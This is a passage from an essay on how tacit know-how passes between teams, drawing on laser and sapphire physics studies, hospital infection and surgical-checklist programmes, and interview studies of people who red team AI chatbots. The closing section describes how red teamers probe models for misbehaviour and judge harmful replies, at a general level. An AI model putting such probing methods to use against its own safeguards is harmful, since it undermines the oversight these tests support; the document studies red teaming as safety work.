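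Authors also left things out on purpose. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Another physicist complained of "pseudo publications", which look like full articles but withhold information. Collins thinks the early articles did little more than claim priority. The failure to build the device from these articles is therefore weak evidence that the know-how could not be written down, since the authors had not tried to do so.

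A better test of written instructions had begun by the time Collins published. A later journal article gave scale drawings, photographs, coordinates for the curved surfaces, instructions for making a special cutting tool, and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it. Its members first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call, they decided to use graphite electrodes instead of aluminium and to pay someone else to machine them. Collins did not yet know whether their laser would work. Because of the call, even this attempt could not show what a full written account achieves without any contact.

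### Visits, calls and moves of staff

Collins mapped twelve transfers of know-how between laboratories. Four involved a long-term move by a visiting fellow, a student or someone who worked at the source laboratory for a while. The others relied on visits and telephone calls. Collins counted calls as contact and did not compare laboratories that had only phoned with those that had seen a working laser. The study therefore shows that successful builders had talked to other builders, but not that they needed to meet in person.

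Contact was often not enough either. Researchers would visit a working laser, go home, build one that failed, and then make more visits and calls. Collins thinks this was inevitable because researchers at the source laboratories did not understand their own devices. One developer had four conflicting theories of how his laser worked. One physicist said laboratories did not normally demonstrate their big lasers because the lasers ran perhaps one day in five. A group outside the original seven built what looked to them like an exact copy of a successful laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

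It also mattered whom the learners talked to. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had a working laser of its own. Two people described failing to learn from someone who had "all the particulars" but had never built one. These are only two cases, but they suggest that safety teams would gain more from an hour with the people who run the tests than from meetings between policy staff or from a well-informed go-between.

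Most transfers began through existing ties. In six of the twelve, the two laboratories had already exchanged information about other kinds of laser or about electronics. Another five began through personal acquaintance. In one of these, a member of the laboratory seeking help had been best man at the wedding of a man who worked in another department of the source laboratory. Only one transfer started with a letter to strangers, and it was fragile until the learners began to place students at the source laboratory. On this evidence, two safety teams on different continents with no common friends or former colleagues would have trouble even starting a transfer.

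The British universities hardly helped each other. Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven laboratories, eight had not heard of each other's work on the laser. When Collins's interviews revealed who else was working on it, nobody made a new contact. He later told one laboratory about useful progress at another, but the laboratory he told still did nothing. He attributes this mainly to competition. Small university groups feared that larger ones would pick up their ideas and move faster. Grimbledon was so far ahead that it had little to fear, and it became the laboratory everyone asked for help.

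Competitors seldom refused a visit outright. Some showed only part of the apparatus. Others answered every question but volunteered nothing, which works because a visitor does not know what to ask. One scientist said he had told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins got people to admit to this tactic only by pressing them on technical details. An AI company could withhold information in the same way when a competitor for its customers visits, and the visitors might leave believing they had seen everything.

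Helping other laboratories also takes up the time of the one with the expertise. One of the laser's inventors estimated that he travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and that requests for lectures and conference appearances stopped his development work throughout the year. Grimbledon became harder to contact as it received more enquiries.

The study does not show that contact was the only way to get a TEA laser. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were at most six months behind Origin in building the more advanced version, although they seem not to have thought of the simpler idea. Collins accepts that a laboratory could reinvent the device without reading the literature. One British laboratory failed to build a laser and bought one from a manufacturer.

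Collins acknowledged that he had picked a case that suited his argument. The field was new, so the physicists had not learned the relevant skills during their training, and the skills were visible in the equipment they built. He doubted he could have made the point so easily with an established or theoretical field. AI safety testing is also new, which makes the comparison fairer than it might be. But seven British laboratories, most of them about a year into the work, are a small sample from which to conclude that nobody can learn from papers. A laboratory that can phone Grimbledon has little reason to keep working alone, so the study provides little evidence about whether it would eventually have succeeded that way.

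### The Q of sapphire

The second study concerns a result that a team led by Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University had reported for about 20 years before anyone in the West could repeat it.

A crystal rings like a bell when something sets it vibrating, and its quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. The vibration falls to half its size in about 0.22 × Q/f seconds, where f is the number of vibrations per second, about 40,000 for the crystals in this study. The Russians reported a Q of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature, so the ringing would take about 37 minutes to halve. The best Western value was about 50 million, which gives a time of less than five minutes. Western physicists wanted high-Q mirrors for the next generation of gravitational-wave detectors because such mirrors add less noise.

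As Collins explains, the experimenter hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, makes it vibrate with an electric field, switches the field off, and uses a laser to track how the vibration decays. Any energy that escapes into the thread, its clamp, or the remaining air makes the measured Q lower than the sapphire's true Q. Most of the skill is in preventing these losses.

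Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow all fell short of the Moscow results. Some Western scientists suspected that the Russians had better crystals rather than better methods, because early Russian work on sapphire had been used in guidance systems for cruise missiles. The Russians did nothing to correct this impression. Some Western universities made it known that they did not trust the Moscow results at all.

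In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a member of the Moscow team, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. In the summer of 1999 Checkhov returned with another piece of sapphire. He and the Glasgow physicists worked for about 90 hours in a week, and in mid-June they measured a Q of more than 100 million, the first such value measured in the West. They got a similar result from sapphire grown in America, which made it hard to keep attributing the high values to the Russian crystals. A member of the Glasgow group then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

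Collins, who watched some of the work in Glasgow, gives unusually specific details of what the visitors had learned:

- The Glasgow group had been pumping air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov halved this and accepted a poorer vacuum, because he needed the best vacuum only for the final measurement.
- Glasgow had hung its crystals on suspensions about as long as those in a full-size detector. Checkhov kept his as short as possible, so that the suspension was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy.
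- Glasgow had used steel piano wire. Checkhov brought fine Chinese silk thread, having found that other kinds of silk gave lower values. Tungsten wire could do better still, but it needed careful polishing and a nearly perfect clamp, so he saved it for the last runs.
- The thread needed grease where it touched the crystal. Too little made the thread stick and slip, and too much made the crystal wobble. Checkhov sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Glasgow copied the ear method and found that only some people's skin worked, which led to notebook entries about switching from "George-grease back to Fred-grease".

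Checkhov also kept varying the set-up by tiny amounts for days before he accepted a value. The Glasgow group had been inclined to stop after several runs agreed in one morning.

Several of these points, including the importance of clamping, were already in print. The Moscow team wrote in its book, available in English since 1985, that a film of fat at the contact points was important, and even suggested pork fat. The book also had a drawing of a crystal on a very short suspension, but Collins notes that a reader could easily take this for a schematic. So readers could learn the facts but had little idea which ones deserved days of attention. Collins thinks language cannot state exactly how much care a step needs, and that the Glasgow group learned the right amount by seeing how much Checkhov took.

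This is better evidence than the laser study that some know-how is hard to write down, because the Moscow team wrote down a good deal of it and readers still missed it. But a visit may not have been the only way to help readers. Nobody tried adding a note that a run with the wrong amount of grease can lose most of the Q, which would have helped readers see where to look, or filming Checkhov at work, which might have shown much of the rest.

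Western groups took up the measurement because they wanted sapphire mirrors, so they were probably not trying to repeat it for most of the 20 years after the first Russian claims. Collins attributes "at least some" of the delay to the failure to pass on tacit knowledge, but does not say how much. In July 1999, only weeks after Glasgow's success, an Australian group briefly reported repeating the result on its own, with a tungsten suspension. If that report was right, the visits may have brought the result forward by very little.

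### Trust before success

The Glasgow group came to believe the Russian result within days of arriving in Moscow, because of the people doing the experiments and the care they took. Their belief then survived what looked like strong evidence against it. Checkhov had left a piece of sapphire in Glasgow that he said could reach a high Q. The group spent three weeks trying 20 different suspensions, each at several pressures, but measured a Q no higher than about 20 million. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had said. Collins remarks that people would treat such an exchange as almost disproving a claimed paranormal effect, for example. The Glasgow team's leader, called Donald in the study, told Collins it had not shaken their belief.

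As Donald explained it, while they worked together Checkhov would suggest a small change and the reading would improve, or he would warn that a change would make things worse, and it did. The Glasgow group could check dozens of these small predictions on the spot. They trusted him because of that record and because they liked him. A safety team could earn trust in a similar way on a shared screen, by predicting, before anyone runs the prompts, which rewording will make a model refuse.

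This trust led the Glasgow group to redouble its efforts after the visits. But Donald gave his account after the trust had proved justified. If the Russian value had been wrong, the same days of hard work and good company might have led a group to keep looking for a nonexistent effect for another year, and Collins has no such case for comparison. The study is therefore good evidence that contact creates trust, but weaker evidence that the trust tends to be deserved.

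Of the early cases, this one most resembles relations between Western and Chinese developers. The Cold War had left Russian and Western physicists with few social ties, and Westerners found it hard to judge Russian universities and research groups. The Glasgow group came to trust the Moscow group after a few days in Moscow, but it did not get its first high reading until the third visit. The groups were not complete strangers, though. Braginsky had been well known among gravitational-wave physicists for two decades, partly because the Caltech theorist Kip Thorne had vouched for him. The Glasgow group also had no commercial reason to hide anything from the Moscow group.

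### Skills that nobody practises

A skill that passes only between people can disappear. In a 1995 article on nuclear weapons design, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that explicit knowledge is hard to lose once enough libraries hold it, but that tacit skills decay without practice and die out if no new generation learns them. People might later recreate such a skill, as some archaeologists have done with flint toolmaking, but they would have to go through something like the original invention again and could not be sure they had arrived at the same skill.

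Some of the evidence comes from the history of the atomic bomb. The first American designers expected the work to be easy once they had the materials. Early plans for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for a few dozen people, but its technical staff reached about 3,000 in under three years. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, MacKenzie and Spinardi add that Soviet physicists had a spy's detailed description of an American design and still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on that project.

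These comparisons are suggestive, but they mix the effect of know-how with other causes of delay. The Soviet Union was rebuilding after a devastating war and had to create an industry to make the material. In Britain, the work was slow even after people who had been there came home, which counts against the view that moving staff solves the problem. But those people may have known only their own part of the work, or the British project may have had less money. Each country did the work only once, so the causes of delay are hard to separate.

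The other main evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. Designers insisted that their large computer simulations did not remove the need for human judgment. In 1995 the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling as people retired. Designers and others had long used full-scale tests to learn whose judgment was good, and many designers worried about relying on simulation alone once testing stopped. They also had an interest in saying so, because the need for their skill was a reason to keep the laboratories open.

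MacKenzie gives three reasons not to overstate how hard lost skills are to rebuild. Later programmes know from earlier ones roughly how hard the task is, people can bring relevant skills from neighbouring industries, and a cruder approach might need less skill. All three apply to safety testing as well. A developer that disbands its red team keeps the reports and the attack library but loses the people who could look at an unfamiliar model and guess where it might fail. It could probably rebuild the team faster than it first built it, because people from security testing and machine learning have similar skills. But models change quickly, so even if the same people return after a year without practice, their judgment may be out of date.

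### Replication in psychology

Most of the field evidence is 25 to 50 years old, from before scientists routinely shared code and data online. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) examined which of the earlier findings still hold. They followed 16 Dutch projects that repeated well-known studies in psychology and related fields, all funded by one programme. They interviewed the 16 project leaders and about 20 other researchers, observed work at six projects, and collected about 200 documents such as protocols and emails.

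Most of the researchers expected the work to be easy, and one said that they would "just follow their procedure". They then found the instructions vague, or found a different meaning each time they read them, and many had to ask the original authors. A researcher whom the study calls Celine thought the paper she was copying was good, but said her team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to its authors.

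The projects put protocols, materials and code online so that others could copy them, but this had not removed the problem. The manager of a laboratory that took part in several large joint replications still had to arrange a video call to clarify a protocol written for other laboratories to follow. Another researcher doubted that anyone would work through everything her team was posting, because there was so much of it.

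Experimenters also needed skills they could not learn from a protocol. In one study, they had to be "strict and cold" so that participants would feel stressed. A new assistant learned this by copying her supervisor, who also had trainees go through the experiment as participants to learn how it felt. In another study, the experimenter had to be calm and gentle, and the project leader learned this by watching earlier videos of the experiment. Learning to use an eye tracker, which records where someone is looking, took repeated practice and a list of people to phone for help.

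The missing details came from the original authors, by message or call, while the bodily and social skills mostly came from colleagues in the copying laboratory or from a recording. None of the cases depended on a long visit to the original laboratory. The cases support Collins's view that written instructions are incomplete, but suggest that teams who already share training can often fill the gaps with a few questions. Brenninkmeijer and colleagues did not compare projects that contacted the authors with projects that did not, so they cannot say how much the questions improved the results.

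They revise Collins on other points. He had found that scientists rarely repeat a study exactly, and do so mainly when they doubt it, but many of these psychologists had no particular doubts and wanted a more precise estimate of an effect. Peterson and Panofsky (2021), in *Self-correction in science*, distinguish diagnostic replication, which checks whether a claim is true, from integrative replication, which repeats a result in order to build on it. Integration is common, and it is usually a developer's motive for adopting a published safety test. The developer may not care whether it reproduces the published number exactly, as long as the test finds problems in its own models.

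The psychologists handled disputed results differently too. Collins expected people to argue about whether a copy was competent after they saw its results, because nobody has an independent way to tell. The Dutch teams tried to have that argument beforehand by writing down what would count as a successful replication, and they often sent the plan to the original authors for comment. In one project, where the original study had reported that 98% of participants behaved as predicted, the team debated whether 75% or 50% would be enough. The member who preferred 50% eventually gave way, partly because reviewers might find that threshold too lenient.

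Two safety teams could agree, before either runs the other's evaluation, how far apart their scores may be before they look for a missing detail. This would not end every dispute. In a joint study across several laboratories, the experiment met the written criteria for a successful replication in most laboratories but not all. Some members said that the criteria covered only the last part of the experiment, and that participants had behaved similarly enough throughout to count it as a success everywhere. Others wanted to keep to the criteria. Everyone accepted the data, but they argued for a long time about how to word the paper.

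## Comparisons of hospitals copying a safety programme

A few people at a bench can build a laser or measure a crystal, but a safety procedure works only if many people in an organisation keep following it, including those who find it a nuisance. Hospitals provide the best evidence on how such procedures spread, because thousands of them have adopted the same written procedures and they count infections and deaths. A hospital can approve the text and tell staff to use it, but it has put the procedure into practice only if staff follow it even when they are busy or a senior colleague objects.

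### The Michigan programme

A central line is a tube that doctors put into a large vein to give drugs and fluids, but it can also let bacteria into the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reports on a programme to prevent these infections in Michigan's intensive care units. The programme promoted five practices: washing hands, cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, using full sterile barriers, avoiding the vein in the groin, and removing lines that patients no longer need.

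The 103 units that sent in data recorded 375,757 catheter-days, or days on which a patient had a line in place. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. In a unit with ten lines in use every day, that would mean about 5 infections a year instead of 28. The median rate fell from 2.7 to 0 within three months, so at least half the units were reporting no infections by then.

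The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether rates would have fallen anyway. Later studies suggest that the programme had an effect. One found that deaths in hospital fell more in 95 participating hospitals than in 364 others in the surrounding region, although deaths within 30 days did not fall more. Another randomly assigned hospitals outside Michigan to the programme, and those using it improved faster than the general trend.

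### What the checklist left out

Popular accounts credited a simple checklist of the five practices. Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) call this a myth in *Explaining Michigan*. Two of the five authors had led the programme, and the other three were social scientists who interviewed them and studied the original plan. Together they worked out which parts of the programme had been planned and which had developed along the way.

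| Part of the programme | In the original plan | Added along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | A nurse watches each insertion and stops the doctor if a step is missed | Nurses could phone the programme's leaders if a doctor refused to stop |
| Infection data | Units send in their rates every month | Leaders contacted the chief executives of hospitals that sent nothing; units put up posters counting infection-free weeks |
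| Meetings | Coaching calls and workshops | Participating teams led most of the agenda and discussed how to handle colleagues who would not cooperate |

The checklist therefore also let nurses supervise doctors, reversing the usual order. Doctors complained that it might make them look stupid in front of colleagues, and nurses did not want doctors to snap at them. The leaders encouraged senior doctors to ask nurses to challenge them. No nurse ever phoned the leaders to report a doctor, but some got their way by threatening to. Nurses at a hospital that copied only the checklist would not have been able to make that threat.

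The programme also relied on peer pressure. Forty units signed up at first, others asked to join as word spread, and staying out may eventually have looked bad. Up to 500 people attended the residential workshops, which came to include a cocktail hour. Each hospital could compare its own infection rate with anonymous figures from the others, and some teams revealed their identities to each other to discuss the differences.

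Dixon-Woods and colleagues were able to write down most of this know-how. The leaders had left it out of the plan partly because they did not yet know it mattered, which Collins would call unrecognised knowledge. Lack of space also played a part. *In This Issue*, the introduction to the Milbank Quarterly issue that carried the Dixon-Woods article, notes that clinical journals generally leave little room to explain how a programme works. Dixon-Woods and colleagues warn of "cargo cult" copying, a phrase adapted from the physicist Richard Feynman. He described islanders who had seen wartime planes bring goods and who built imitation runways and wooden headphones in the hope that the planes would return.

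Nobody observed the units while the programme was running, so the explanation rests largely on the memories of two people who led it. Their role might have inclined them to think leadership was important. Dixon-Woods and colleagues present their account as a set of hypotheses. The units also received the checklist, calls, workshops and data as a package, so the Michigan results cannot show how much the checklist would have achieved alone.

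### Matching Michigan

The National Patient Safety Agency, a government body, tried to copy the Michigan programme in England between April 2009 and March 2011. Its project, Matching Michigan, ran in more than 200 intensive care units. Michigan's scientific leaders advised the project and supplied their materials, so the English team had direct contact with the programme's originators.

In adult units, the infection rate fell 60%, from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter-days among the first units to join to 1.48 across all units at the end. In children's units it fell from 5.65 to 2.89, but there were too few of these units to rule out chance.

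The units joined the programme in four groups, one after another, so the study could track infection rates in units still waiting to start. Each new group started with a rate close to the one the previous group had reached after its training. Infections that patients had caught before they entered intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell in step with the rest. Training did not speed up the decline. Rates were falling across English hospitals, and the programme's own contribution was too small or too mixed up with that trend to measure. If every unit had started at once, as in a simple before-and-after study, the fall in infections would have looked like a result of the programme.

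Staff in the waiting units could read about the methods on the programme's website from the start, which makes the programme's effect harder to estimate. If those units improved because staff read the website, that would be evidence that written material can spread a practice without training. England had also made the main practices national policy in 2007, two years before the programme began.

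Another weakness of the data is that doctors usually find a bloodstream infection only if they send a blood sample for testing. In 17 units that let outside reviewers check their records, the number of samples ranged from 4.8 to 39.6 per 100 patient-days. A unit that tests little can report a low rate because it misses infections, just as a weak red team can report that a model is safe because it misses problems. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a more recent paper on surveillance from 2017 to 2023, still gives the 60% fall but attributes it to system-wide changes as well as the programme. It also reports that units varied substantially in how they detected and reported infections, which led to the creation of a standard national system.

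### Inside the English units

For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing staff in 19 intensive care units, 17 of which were in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. Staff in one unit said the programme had transformed their work. In five others, it had strengthened existing efforts. In the remaining 11 programme units, staff gave it little credit for anything beyond a new system for collecting data.

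Hygiene during insertions was mostly very good, even in the two units outside the programme. The surrounding routines were followed much less consistently. Only eight of the 17 participating units understood that staff should use the checklist during the insertion rather than fill it in afterwards, and only two consistently did so. Three units displayed their infection rates where staff could see them. One unit's safety team met only by email.

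The organisers had also cut back the parts of the programme that brought people together. Michigan's units had weekly coaching calls at the start and met every six months. Each English group had two training days, and the organisers dropped the conference calls because few people joined. Staff from different units seldom met again, which may be why most believed that their own habits were typical. Many doctors and nurses also saw the programme as another government order.

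The transformed unit had discovered that its infection rate was much higher than its staff had thought. A determined young consultant (a senior doctor) built a team of doctors and nurses, and chose confident senior nurses to watch insertions and interrupt. The consultants had nurses watch them too, so that junior doctors could see that the rules applied to everyone. Infections fell to zero. This unit had the same training days and materials as the others, which suggests that local leadership and a problem that staff recognised made the difference. It is only one unit, though, and Dixon-Woods and colleagues could not independently verify the infection rates.

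Weak adoption can be mistaken for missing tacit knowledge, since in both cases people have the document but not the result. The Glasgow physicists were trying hard but lacked know-how, whereas many of the English units were not trying very hard because their staff thought they had already solved the problem, and some of them may have been right. One junior doctor knew the correct procedure for inserting lines but lacked the power to follow it, and described wearing gloves but no other protective clothing because a particular consultant insisted on it.

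Some know-how seems to have been missing. Units that filled in the checklist afterwards had misunderstood its purpose, which one clear sentence might have fixed. Knowing how to win over a sceptical senior colleague is harder to put into a sentence. But some units ignored most of the programme and still had low infection rates, so hospitals did not need to copy Michigan's routine or have contact with Michigan to reach the same result. Contact might still have helped the units that were doing badly.

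### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is a more direct test of what a document can do. It has 19 items and aims to improve communication in the operating team and make care more consistent. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of it in eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. Complications fell from 11.0% of patients to 7.0%, and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%. MDedge's *Reliance on Checklist Cuts Surgical Deaths* puts the number of patients at more than 7,600. Britain's National Health Service started a nationwide programme within weeks.

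From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital introduced its checklist with three months afterwards. It covered 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily be chance, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

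The checklist may still have prevented some deaths. The death rates imply about six fewer deaths per 10,000 operations, which would matter if the difference were real. After adjusting for differences between patients, Urbach and colleagues put the odds of death after the checklist was introduced at between 0.80 and 1.03 times the odds before. This range is consistent with a reduction of up to about a fifth, but not with the near-halving in the eight-hospital study. Part of the gap between the studies may come from their patients, since Ontario's death rate before the checklist was already lower than the eight-hospital rate after it.

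Hospitals may also have adopted the checklist only on paper, although they reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports a sceptical response from Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard. Almost all the hospitals provided training or made some other special effort, but the province did not require formal team training or a standard way of introducing the checklist. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the original study, the studies that found large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer one covering the whole hospital stay.

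After a Dutch hospital made the checklist mandatory, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations. Compared with the period before, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients with a fully completed checklist, but 57% higher for those with none. Skipping the checklist is unlikely to have raised the odds of death above their earlier level, so much of the difference probably arose because staff skip paperwork when a patient is in danger. The same bias would make full use look more effective than it is.

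The checklist may also never have done as much as the first study suggested. Staff who know that researchers are watching may work more carefully, and the study had no control group. In a 2012 review, Borchard and colleagues pooled three before-and-after studies and found 43% fewer deaths. Pooling makes the estimate more precise but does not remove a weakness that all three studies share. Studies that find a benefit are also more likely to be published. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more, so the checklist would have looked like a success if only the six had published their results.

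The Ontario result could therefore mean that the checklist works but hospitals did not really adopt it, or that the checklist has little effect. Finding out which would require observers in operating theatres and, ideally, a trial that randomly assigned hospitals to the checklist alone or to the checklist with team training.

### Copying a written safety procedure

The hospital cases suggest that someone copying a written safety procedure should ask who can stop the work when a step is missed, and what happens to that person afterwards. Two AI developers could have nearly identical safety frameworks, yet a tester's objection might delay a release at one and only be filed at the other. The frameworks might not show this difference, but a developer could explain it in a few pages if it wanted to. A visit would help the copier see how the procedure works, but would not give the copier's own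 testers any authority.

The English experience is also evidence against relying on a few meetings between leaders. If Dixon-Woods and colleagues are right about Michigan, much of the useful contact was between the participating units, which saw each other's results and compared excuses for poor ones. AI developers would find such contact harder to arrange because they compete and some of their test results are sensitive.

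Hospitals also have advantages that AI developers lack. An intensive care unit can count its infections every month and learn that it is doing worse than it thought. Some harms that AI developers most want to prevent are rare or have never happened, so a developer whose staff follow a procedure superficially could have the same clean record as one whose staff follow it properly. The five practices in Michigan also had good evidence behind them and changed little from year to year, whereas developers have to keep revising their tests as models change. These differences probably make an AI safety procedure harder to copy from a written description than a hospital one. However, a developer can build some steps into its software, for example by blocking a release until someone uploads the test results. This could enforce the upload without anyone having to confront a senior colleague, but it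 would not ensure that anyone had read the results.

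## Interviews with people who red team AI systems

The hospitals were copying practices that others had already worked out, but a red team has to decide for itself what to look for, and authors seldom describe how they decided. Several groups of researchers have therefore interviewed red teamers about how they work.

### Who the researchers asked

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) conducted the earliest of these studies, *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. They interviewed 28 people who were getting chatbots to misbehave, mostly for fun, and sharing the results. They began with the most active people in online discussions and asked each one for further names. The group included professors, artists, a security tester and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers invited participants to share their screens and demonstrate,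 because people can often show a skill they cannot describe. They sorted almost 27 hours of video into themes.

The people Inie and colleagues interviewed had no agreed name for what they did. Some compared it to alchemy or magic. One rejected the word "toolbox", because people know what a tool does, and said he had a "pile of powders and potions". The researchers concluded that the craft depends on tacit knowledge and experience, and that some of the craft is lost when people automate it. Many of the techniques had stopped working by the time the paper came out, so the study is now mainly a record of how the practice began.

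Most of the learning happened online. One participant estimated that at most a dozen people on Twitter were really active, and said they traded ideas in group chats. Even professional red teamers built their first collections of techniques by copying what people did on Twitter. Group chats are a form of direct contact, though they take much less effort than a visit.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China whose jobs involved red teaming or similar work. They included staff and contractors at technology companies, university researchers, and an outside expert on a government project. More than half had under a year's experience. The researchers asked about daily work, tools and relations with colleagues, and found that organisations' ways of working often hindered red teaming. Companies resisted findings that would force big changes, or did only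 the minimum that regulators required. Some teams also fell into habits that made them less inventive.

For the newest study, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues looked for people who had published collections of test prompts or done research with them. They identified 107 people, invited 76 and interviewed 22, 19 of them in English, two in Chinese and one in Spanish. Fifteen were PhD students, and all had a background in computer science. Only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part.

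Twenty of the 22 interviewees saw red teaming as a search through an endless space of possible questions, and cared about how many different failures they found. The other two saw it as sorting replies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and cared about how well their results matched a set of labels. Two teams could read the same paper and come away with different ideas of what red teaming was for, depending on what they had studied before.

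### Choosing threats and testers

Before a red team tests a system, it has to decide whose behavior might cause harm. Microsoft has written down a good deal about this step. Its AI red team, formed in 2018, had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) lists what the team records about each case: the system, the person the tester imitates, the techniques, the weakness and the resulting harm. The person may be a scammer, or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. The team starts from a possible harm and works back to how it might come about. It also skips tests that would waste time, such as testing a small model for expert knowledge it doesn't have.

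A newcomer could copy these categories quickly but would still have to decide whom to imitate. When Ren and colleagues asked red teamers whom they were trying to protect, some answered vaguely, naming people who believe things easily, teenagers, or only the company's own customers. Others did not have to choose, because they worked from lists of banned words. Government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion had compiled one such list of four or five thousand terms. A team that only checks a list like this will miss any harm that isn't on it.

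Ten of the people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed reused existing collections of prompts and generally adopted the collections' definitions of harm. Others made their own choices. One participant, who was building a collection about social stigmas, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. A reader of that collection sees the stigmas that remain and has little reason to ask about the others, which is a case of mismatched salience. Publishing the discarded stigmas with a reason for each would mostly fix this.

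The next step is to find people with the right expertise. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) classifies earlier exercises by the number of testers, whether they worked alone or in teams, and whether they were expert red teamers, specialists in another subject, crowdworkers or members of the public. Authors can report all of this in a sentence, but it is harder to explain what made a particular tester useful. Teams also often lack the people they need. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, most company employees who do this work know little about linguistics, history, law or ethics. None of the 22 people in the 2026 study had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

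Experts also need help to apply what they know. A Chinese company building an AI therapist brought in psychologists, who recommended standard questionnaires. These worked in a clinic, but users found them confusing or tiresome when a chatbot asked the questions, so the company shortened them. Its staff could have published that lesson, but only after making the mistake.

Eight of the 22 had people mark at least some of the model's answers, and most of the participants reported no particular criterion for choosing these markers. Some used students or colleagues. If the markers' backgrounds affected the marks, this would be unrecognised knowledge, because neither the authors nor their readers would know about it.

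### Noticing an odd answer and judging how bad it is

Red teamers are most likely to mention intuition when they explain how they decide what to try next. One of Inie and colleagues' participants said that much of the work depended on "being able to make snap judgments" about what would succeed. Of Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge, this is closest to uncognised knowledge, which people use without knowing how.

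But the same participant could explain some of it. He imagined writing directions for a diligent person with a high-school education who was not allowed to ask questions, then looked at the response and worked backwards from each problem. Inie and colleagues also sorted what their participants did into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, and most of the categories in later lists by other researchers overlap with theirs. So red teamers can name their techniques, but they struggle to explain why one reply made them curious and the next did not.

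A researcher in Ren and colleagues' study said that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for the faults they expect from that training, and become less creative. This fits the worry that teams who learn from each other will share blind spots.

After a tester notices something odd, the team has to decide whether it is a failure and how much it matters. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* describes this decision as a judgment about norms. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events for the paper. One interviewee defined a failure as a case where a person would say "this shouldn't have happened".

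People disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. Participants in the 2026 study could not settle whether a model that supplies a pop song's lyrics has broken copyright. A researcher working abroad struggled to mark questions about cannabis because the law there differed from the law at home. Another participant said a model may answer a dangerous question with useless fiction, and it is unclear whether this counts as harmful. One participant asked a model in English and in Chinese whether long phone use harms the eyes. It gave a cruelly sarcastic warning in English and told the user not to worry in Chinese.

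Much of this knowledge is taught by pointing to examples, and some teams are writing those examples down. Microsoft was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. The guidelines were to include scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and possible harms sorted by severity. OpenAI publishes rules for its models with examples. In one, a maths tutor should keep giving hints even when the pupil demands the full solution.

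Examples help less where two communities disagree. Microsoft found that a model with English-only safety training also refused harmful requests fairly reliably in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. A team in Seattle could therefore check whether a model refuses in Chinese without knowing much about China. But to decide what it should refuse there, the team would need people who know how Chinese users would react to the answer.

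### Stopping, and getting a finding fixed

Inie and colleagues found no clear rule for when to stop. Most of the hobbyists spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt and stopped when the output seemed good enough. Most kept no organised record of what they had tried, although many thought they should. One participant described keeping notes partly "internally in my brain", and another could not recall a model they had failed to break.

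A team that wanted to learn from such testers how long to keep trying would find that nobody had counted the attempts. Where testers do keep logs, the problem is again mismatched salience, because they do not think their failed attempts are worth printing and readers do not ask for them. Collins's suggestion that scientists report how many attempts they needed would help.

Readers need to interpret even published numbers. When Microsoft tested an image generator for gender bias, it generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled them by hand. That is enough to spot a common stereotype, but a failure that occurs in 1% of attempts has a 61% chance of not appearing in 50 images (0.99 to the power of 50 is about 0.61). A team that used the same sample size to test for a rarer and more serious harm would learn little from finding no failures.

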